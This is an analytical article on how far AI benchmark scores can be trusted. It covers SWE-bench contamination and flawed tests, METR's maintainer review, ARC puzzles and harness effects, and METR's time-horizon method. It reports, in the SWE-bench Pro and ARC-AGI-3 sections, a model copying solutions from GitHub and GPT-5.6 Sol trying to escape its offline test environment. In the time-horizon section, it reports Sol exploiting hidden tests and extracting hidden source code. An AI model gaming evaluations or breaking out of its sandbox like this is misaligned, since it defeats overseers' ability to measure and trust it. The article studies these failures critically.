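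Identical patches could come from a leaked solution or an obvious repair as well as from memory. The username item needs a tiny change, and the issue text, as Gemini recited it, already includes the new pattern. The other fix is two lines long, and the issue's title describes what those lines must prevent.

The failures on the other seven items are also hard to interpret. Song had chosen three of them because most systems failed them and three because their tests had problems. The model also wrote its patches without seeing the repository, and only 8 of the 35 patches could be applied to the code. An agent that could read the files might have done better.

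Song used a contamination score to sort items into contaminated and genuine groups, then tested whether the groups differed on that same score. Song reports that the groups separated perfectly, with a 1 in 84 probability of this arising by chance, but any nine different numbers split into the top three and the bottom six would give the same result.

### Revealing the issue piece by piece

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested recall in stages. Experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific. They first gave a model the item's ID and a few pieces, without access to the repository, the reference patch or the tests. After each round, they compared its answer with the hidden material and looked for details that the prompt didn't supply. They then revealed more of the issue, asked for more exact recall, or stopped. They recorded whether the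 model recovered the names of affected files or functions, the logic of the fix, or content from the patch or tests.

For every model, more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified items showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the leakage extended to the patch or tests. The 18% is better evidence of memory, because a model that knows Django well can often tell from half an issue which function is at fault, though it may also be able to infer a short fix from a description of the fault. Chen and colleagues don't describe a comparable run on issues written after the models' training, which would show how often a model can produce the same results by inference alone.

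They did use newer issues in a second experiment, which tested whether familiarity with the repositories affects the score. They disguised each repository by renaming its files, classes and functions, reordering its code, and rewriting the code near the fault without changing what it did. Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issues. Software translated between the new names and the real ones, so the tests could stay the same.

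Three models lost 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points on the full benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4, but Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered scores the most. Alone, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The models also took many more steps, mostly to explore the code. On one Django item, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

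The disguise might simply make code harder to work with, since real names carry meaning. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues written by people after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that the disguise is harmless, because chance could hide a loss as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified. The same model lost about a quarter of its passes there, and a quarter of 19 is fewer than five issues.

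Whether familiarity counts as a rival explanation also depends on the claim. An engineer who has worked on Django for years will find faults in it faster, and that is a real skill. But a company using an agent on its private code can't expect the agent to have the same advantage there.

Recall still varies widely between recent models. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, up to 98% of the 12-token sequences in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original code, compared with up to 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that successful answers to test-writing tasks typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference answers. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely on those tasks, though a model could still remember the idea behind an answer.

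### Tests that reject correct patches

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its earlier model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 items, 27.6% of the total, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 items, or about 82.

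In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required a particular implementation. In pylint-4551, the task is to make a diagram tool show type hints, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three faults. The item describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

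The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it comes from items that o3 repeatedly failed, and flawed tests are one cause of such failures. If none of the other 362 items were flawed, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, which is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A system that solved every sound item and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. A system could score higher than that, because a correct patch may happen to pass a flawed test.

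The selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too weak. If a test accepted bad patches, o3 would probably have passed the item consistently, so the engineers would not have reviewed it.

Flawed tests can also help reveal recall, because a model is unlikely to produce an arbitrary name that the issue leaves out unless it remembers the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2.

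This favours prior knowledge over skill, but the model could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the fix. The 31 items account for at most 6.2 points of its score, and they don't show how many of the sound items it also remembered.

### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from other projects. When OpenAI probed models for contamination, it had found less with Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete Pro fix word for word. The best score on Pro's 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

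In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public items were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 public items. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, while a separate review with five engineers per item found 249. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all items and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the items the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken items.

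If 30% of the items are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some because their tests were weak, and others by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 items and repaired or removed 480 of them.

| Main defect | Items | Effect on the score |
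|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment fails | 247 | Lowers it |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | Lowers it |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Raises it |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 22 | Raises it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The figure of 480 is larger than OpenAI's estimate partly because it counts every item whose own files were changed in any way. In 223 items, only the grading files changed, and many of those changes may never have affected a score.

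One item with a weak test asks for a cache, which stores data for reuse. A patch passes even if its cache never stores or returns anything, because the tests check only error handling. Looking up fixes had a larger effect. With internet access, one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 items that it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those items, a loss equal to 15.6 points on the full set.

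The repairs also helped test whether models failed because they lacked skill. One item requires a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test requires the name "Sample", but the instructions had led models to answer "Sample.app", and no system had solved the item. After Dan and colleagues added the naming rule to the instructions and left the test unchanged, all five systems they compared solved it. One added sentence about a file name should not have helped if the models had lacked the skill to write the program.

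Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining items. An engineer who had seen neither the original instructions nor the fix tried each repaired instruction to make sure it contained enough information. But the fixes were public before the models' release, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not prevent memorisation during training. The clearer instructions also make the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work, in which an engineer often has to find out what the user wants.

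### Would the maintainers merge the patch?

A project might not accept a patch even if it passes good tests. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study that used maintainers' decisions as an independent measure. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing where it came from.

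They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even good patches therefore fail some reviews, because maintainers disagree or change their standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that of the human patches:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

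On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted ones. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The calculation counts every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. This seems mostly safe here, because when maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. These patches were not a random sample, though, and OpenAI had looked for items where such errors were likely.

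The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty in the baseline. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had merged them, and that would make the gap look larger. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

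The meaning of the gap depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. This second group is still evidence that a model can fix the fault, but not that it can do an engineer's work.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and could not revise it after feedback, whereas human developers usually go through several rounds of review. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.

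## ARC puzzles: the intended rule, another rule, or the surrounding software

A weak software test can pass a patch that does not fix the fault. A puzzle with one correct answer avoids that problem, but a solver can still reach the answer by a rule the designer did not intend.

The AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a test grid, and gets credit only if every cell is right. The puzzles draw on ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. He claims that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that it allows fair comparisons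 between people and machines.

In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of the test puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 88% on a different test set at its high-effort setting. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, and leading models score near the maximum on it.

### Two rules, one answer

Models usually receive a grid as digits, each standing for a colour. In the invented puzzle below, the input is a row of cells and the output is a single cell.

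| Input | Role | Correct output | Middle-colour rule | Frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | Demonstration | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 3 8 3 3 | Demonstration | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 4 6 | Test | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 5 | Extra test | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The middle-colour rule picks the colour in the middle of the row. The frequency rule picks the least common colour or, if several tie, the one with the second-lowest number. In the row 2 5 7 every colour appears once, so the frequency rule also gives 5. Both rules fit the demonstrations and solve the test, and only the extra row distinguishes them.

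For a puzzle of this kind, a human volunteer gave the middle-colour rule and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the frequency rule. The model's grid was correct. A person looking at colours would be unlikely to think of the frequency rule, because the numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours.

### The rules behind correct answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark with 480 test grids built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They showed the puzzles to three models as digits or as images, and asked for both an output grid and the rule in words. They compared the models' responses with answers and rules from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images.

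The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit the demonstrations. Four of the researchers independently classified a sample of the rules, and pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time. The last four columns of the table divide up each solver's correct grids. All the models could run Python code.

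| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
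| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Given text, o3 scored slightly higher than people given images, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many of their rules were unclear or missing. If all of those were counted as unintended, people's share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits, but o3's share was 30% even with images. The image percentages for Gemini and Claude are each based on only about 30 correct grids.

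Accuracy overstated how often o3 found the intended rule on text items and understated it on image items. o3 gave the intended rule for about 57% of the text items and 40% of the image items, whether or not its grid was correct. Its accuracy was well above the first figure and well below the second. On images, it often found the rule but misread the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Its accuracy was 46 points lower on images than on text, but its rate of giving the intended rule was only 17 points lower.

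The unintended rules matter for Chollet's claim, which is about humanlike reasoning, and for predicting what a model will do on a grid where they give a different answer from the intended rule. Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules wrong, though, and someone who only wants correct grids may not mind them.

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model could find an answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it, and the two matched in 92–98% of cases. But this check can't show which rule the model used when two rules lead to the same grid, and those cases matter most. In the invented puzzle, for example, an answer of 4 fits both rules.

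Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones. By the study's percentages, o3's text grids were correct about 96% of the time when o3 stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. We would expect this difference if the stated rules reflected how the model worked, but hard puzzles could also produce both unintended rules and mistakes. A single correct grid is weak evidence of the intended rule, because it favours that rule over an unintended one by only 0.96/0.55, or about 1.7 to 1.

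A stated rule also describes one response rather than a settled strategy. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 items three times, the overall share of rules in each group hardly changed, but each model's rule stayed in the same group across all three runs on only 54–56% of items.

Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, after replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "&". This removes any numerical order among the colours but leaves the shapes alone. The model's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, but the unfamiliar symbols may just be harder to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would change the numerical order and keep the familiar format.

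Another approach is to see whether a model can use its rule for something else. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles with five new tasks for each puzzle:

- write the rule as a program
- tell valid pairs of grids from corrupted ones
- make up a new valid pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work back from an output to a possible input

The three proprietary models solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. Each of the five models passed every new task for only 21–58% of puzzles. Part of the drop comes from requiring success on every task, since a model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five tasks only 59% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had written correctly as a program. Each task began in a new session, so a model may have inferred a different rule the next time and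 applied it correctly.

More test grids per puzzle should also help to expose an unintended rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each for *ConceptARC at Scale*. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. An unintended rule that works on only some grids would produce this pattern, but so would careless execution of the intended rule. A model that always knew the intended rule and got each grid right 90% of the time would complete all ten on only 35% of puzzles. The wrong grids could help separate these explanations, because a particular unintended rule would produce errors in predictable cells.

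Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network on the puzzles alone. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and for 58% when given 24. Extra demonstrations rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the network more to learn from. The researchers also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations inside Qwen. They have not shown that the model relies on these similarities when it solves a puzzle.

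### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In all these experiments, the puzzle fits into a single prompt. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it also has to keep track of what it has already tried. How well it does this depends partly on the harness, the software around the model.

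The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring at launch compared the agent on each level with the second-best of ten first-time human players:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25% for that level, so a total of 60% does not mean the agent solved 60% of the games. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

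In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes as it plays and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own interface to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model can still use them.

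The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. The table shows four of the six that ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across models because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A harness can contain its builders' knowledge of the games. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

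OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to work with these features and have them in its products, so a test without them is weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use.

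OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its objection to the official harness is reasonable because the same interface can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI that lacked features already available for Claude. Chollet replied that testers may not use harnesses built for the benchmark, but may use general settings open to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

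Each score therefore measures a model and its harness together, since even the Standard harness lets the model keep notes. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models when all of them get little help. The Provider Adapter score is better for predicting what a customer who uses OpenAI's features will get.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the harness adds. The Provider Adapter helps Astra keep its own earlier work, but Astra still has to figure out the games. A harness with a human-written strategy for a particular game provides part of the solution. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

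### Several models under several harnesses

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 54.9 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter adds the other 37.2 points.

A crossed design, in which evaluators run every model under every harness, would separate these effects. Each score then has five parts:

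score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + random variation

The interaction is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular harness. Suppose model A scores 60% with a plain harness and 90% with a richer one, while model B scores 30% and 60%. Both gain 30 points, so there is no interaction, and A leads by 30 points with either harness. If B instead scores 95% with the richer harness, it gains 65 points and overtakes A, so A is better only with the plain harness.

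Astra's two scores fill one row of such a table. They show that Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, but not whether other models would gain as much or whether Astra would keep its lead. Published results fill in a few more cells.

| Model | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning retained, with compaction | Coding environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games | 73.7% on public games |
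| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score | 96.2% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | no score |

The scores not marked as public come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. OpenAI bases its claim that Sol beats Opus 5 on scores of 38.3% and 30.2%, which come from different games as well as different harnesses.

The coding results come from a test by the developer Jeremy Berman, described in 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report. Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of the game so far, but no code specific to ARC. The model wrote 269 programs over 25 games. Berman then ran Sol with nearly the same set-up, using OpenAI's coding tool instead of Anthropic's. In 7 of the 25 sessions, Sol tried to escape its offline test environment to look for answers on the internet.

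Opus 5 led Sol by about 22 points both in Berman's test and with the official harness. This suggests the official harness wasn't the only reason Sol ranked lower. The evidence is weak because Berman reported the scores himself and the two comparisons used different games.

In a more recent self-reported result, Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, put Opus 5 at 99.95%. If that holds up, Astra isn't the only model that can score close to 100% with a suitable harness. When several systems score nearly 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better.

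A fully crossed design isn't possible with the current Provider Adapter, because a model can't use another company's hidden reasoning. Evaluators could instead cross features that work with any model, such as a full history, a written summary or a place to run code. They could also test retained reasoning and compaction separately. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain may therefore come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

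Evaluators would also have to repeat each run. ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, which aren't enough to distinguish an interaction between model and harness from chance. Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, a result odd enough to justify a second run. But Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, so testing three models under three harnesses, with three runs of each pairing, could cost more than half a million dollars. Berman's run with Opus 5 cost $540, so a crossed design on the public games might be affordable, but future models may have trained on those games.

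## METR's time horizon: turning task success into a length of human work

A score of 62.7% on ARC Prize's games means little to anyone who hasn't played them. METR, which ran the study of maintainers' decisions, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

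A two-hour horizon might mean that the model could do half of the tasks that take an engineer two hours at work. That depends on which tasks METR used, whom it timed, what it counted as a success and how it fitted the curve.

### From passes and failures to minutes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

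METR turns the results into a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.
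3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the task length, h the 50% horizon and b the slope, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

This closely resembles item response theory, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty inferred from the models' answers.

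On the original tasks, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two figures determine the slope:

b = ln(0.8/0.2) / (log2 289 − log2 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

With this slope, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by about a third.

### What a shallow slope means

The table compares the predictions for Opus 4.5 with those for an invented model that has the same horizon and a steeper slope.

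| Time the task takes a person | Opus 4.5 (b = 0.41) | Invented model (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 78% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 6% |

The two models would look equal on a chart of 50% horizons, but most people would rather give the invented one a ten-minute job that has to be right. If we extrapolate with the same formula, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

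Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is nearly eleven times shorter. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The estimate is only 27 minutes, so the model's fitted curve has more failures on short tasks than a constant risk would produce.

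A model can have a shallow slope and still be consistent on individual tasks. METR reports that on tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the rate the fitted curves predict, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Much of the uncertainty at a given task length is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and a user could reduce it by learning which kinds of task the model succeeds at.

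Because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, succeeding at more short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

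### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

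METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules. To see why the rule matters so much, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times.

| Cheating attempts | Success rate in the invented example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
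| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

On a curve with a slope of 0.41, raising the success rate at a given task length from 30% to 70% makes the horizon about 18 times longer. When the slope is this shallow, a disagreement over a few attempts changes the horizon by a very large number of hours.

Each way of scoring cheating also measures a different construct. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules, which combines its ability with its willingness to follow them. This is useful to someone deciding whether to delegate work, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures the ability to get a passing grade by any available means. Finding an exploit can take skill, but the contractors' times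 no longer describe the work the model did, because a person may have needed ten hours to write a program that the model never wrote.

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gives an estimate of its honest ability only if it would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. This rule also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

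METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which attempts METR identifies as cheating and how it scores them, and the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The highest figure is also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with these tasks unreliable. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based that judgement on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

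### Whose hours, and how many tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729.

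Changing the tasks affected other models more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The original suite also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 took humans between one and four hours, the range the leading models of 2025 had reached. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even without meaning to.

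The hours also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors had about five years' experience on average but were new to the code. On tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates on these tasks were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. METR therefore suggests comparing the model with a new hire or a freelancer.

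ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task may take longer than that. Taking these failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

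Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard for a model either. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced the assumed straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also warn that nobody knows whether the relationship will stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than the current ones.

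### Automatic grades and usable work

Programs grade METR's tasks, so each task needs clear instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length, but had improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This evidence covers only the moderate messiness that an automatically graded task can have.

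METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded an agent's work in two ways. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points, which is roughly in line with the model's horizon of about an hour. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge as submitted.

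Only four of those 15 passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the average time for the original work. Automatic grading had therefore counted tasks as complete when the agent had done only part of the work.

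None of the four pieces of work that passed was usable, but this is weak evidence about how often passing work is usable, because the true rate could be as high as about 50%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the agent had only basic software and one attempt. In METR's later maintainer study, maintainers would merge some of the newer models' patches, but far fewer than had passed the tests.

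OpenAI has published data on tasks from its own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam interprets the data as showing that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks the extrapolations overestimate what agents can do because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

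As Naam interprets them, the data are evidence against using METR's trend to predict progress on research work. They are weaker evidence on whether METR measured its own tasks correctly, because Naam compares OpenAI's results with forecasts rather than with METR's results for the same models. Four months is also a short period. If employees gave stronger models harder or vaguer assignments, the horizon could grow slowly even while the models improved. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like ordinary work.

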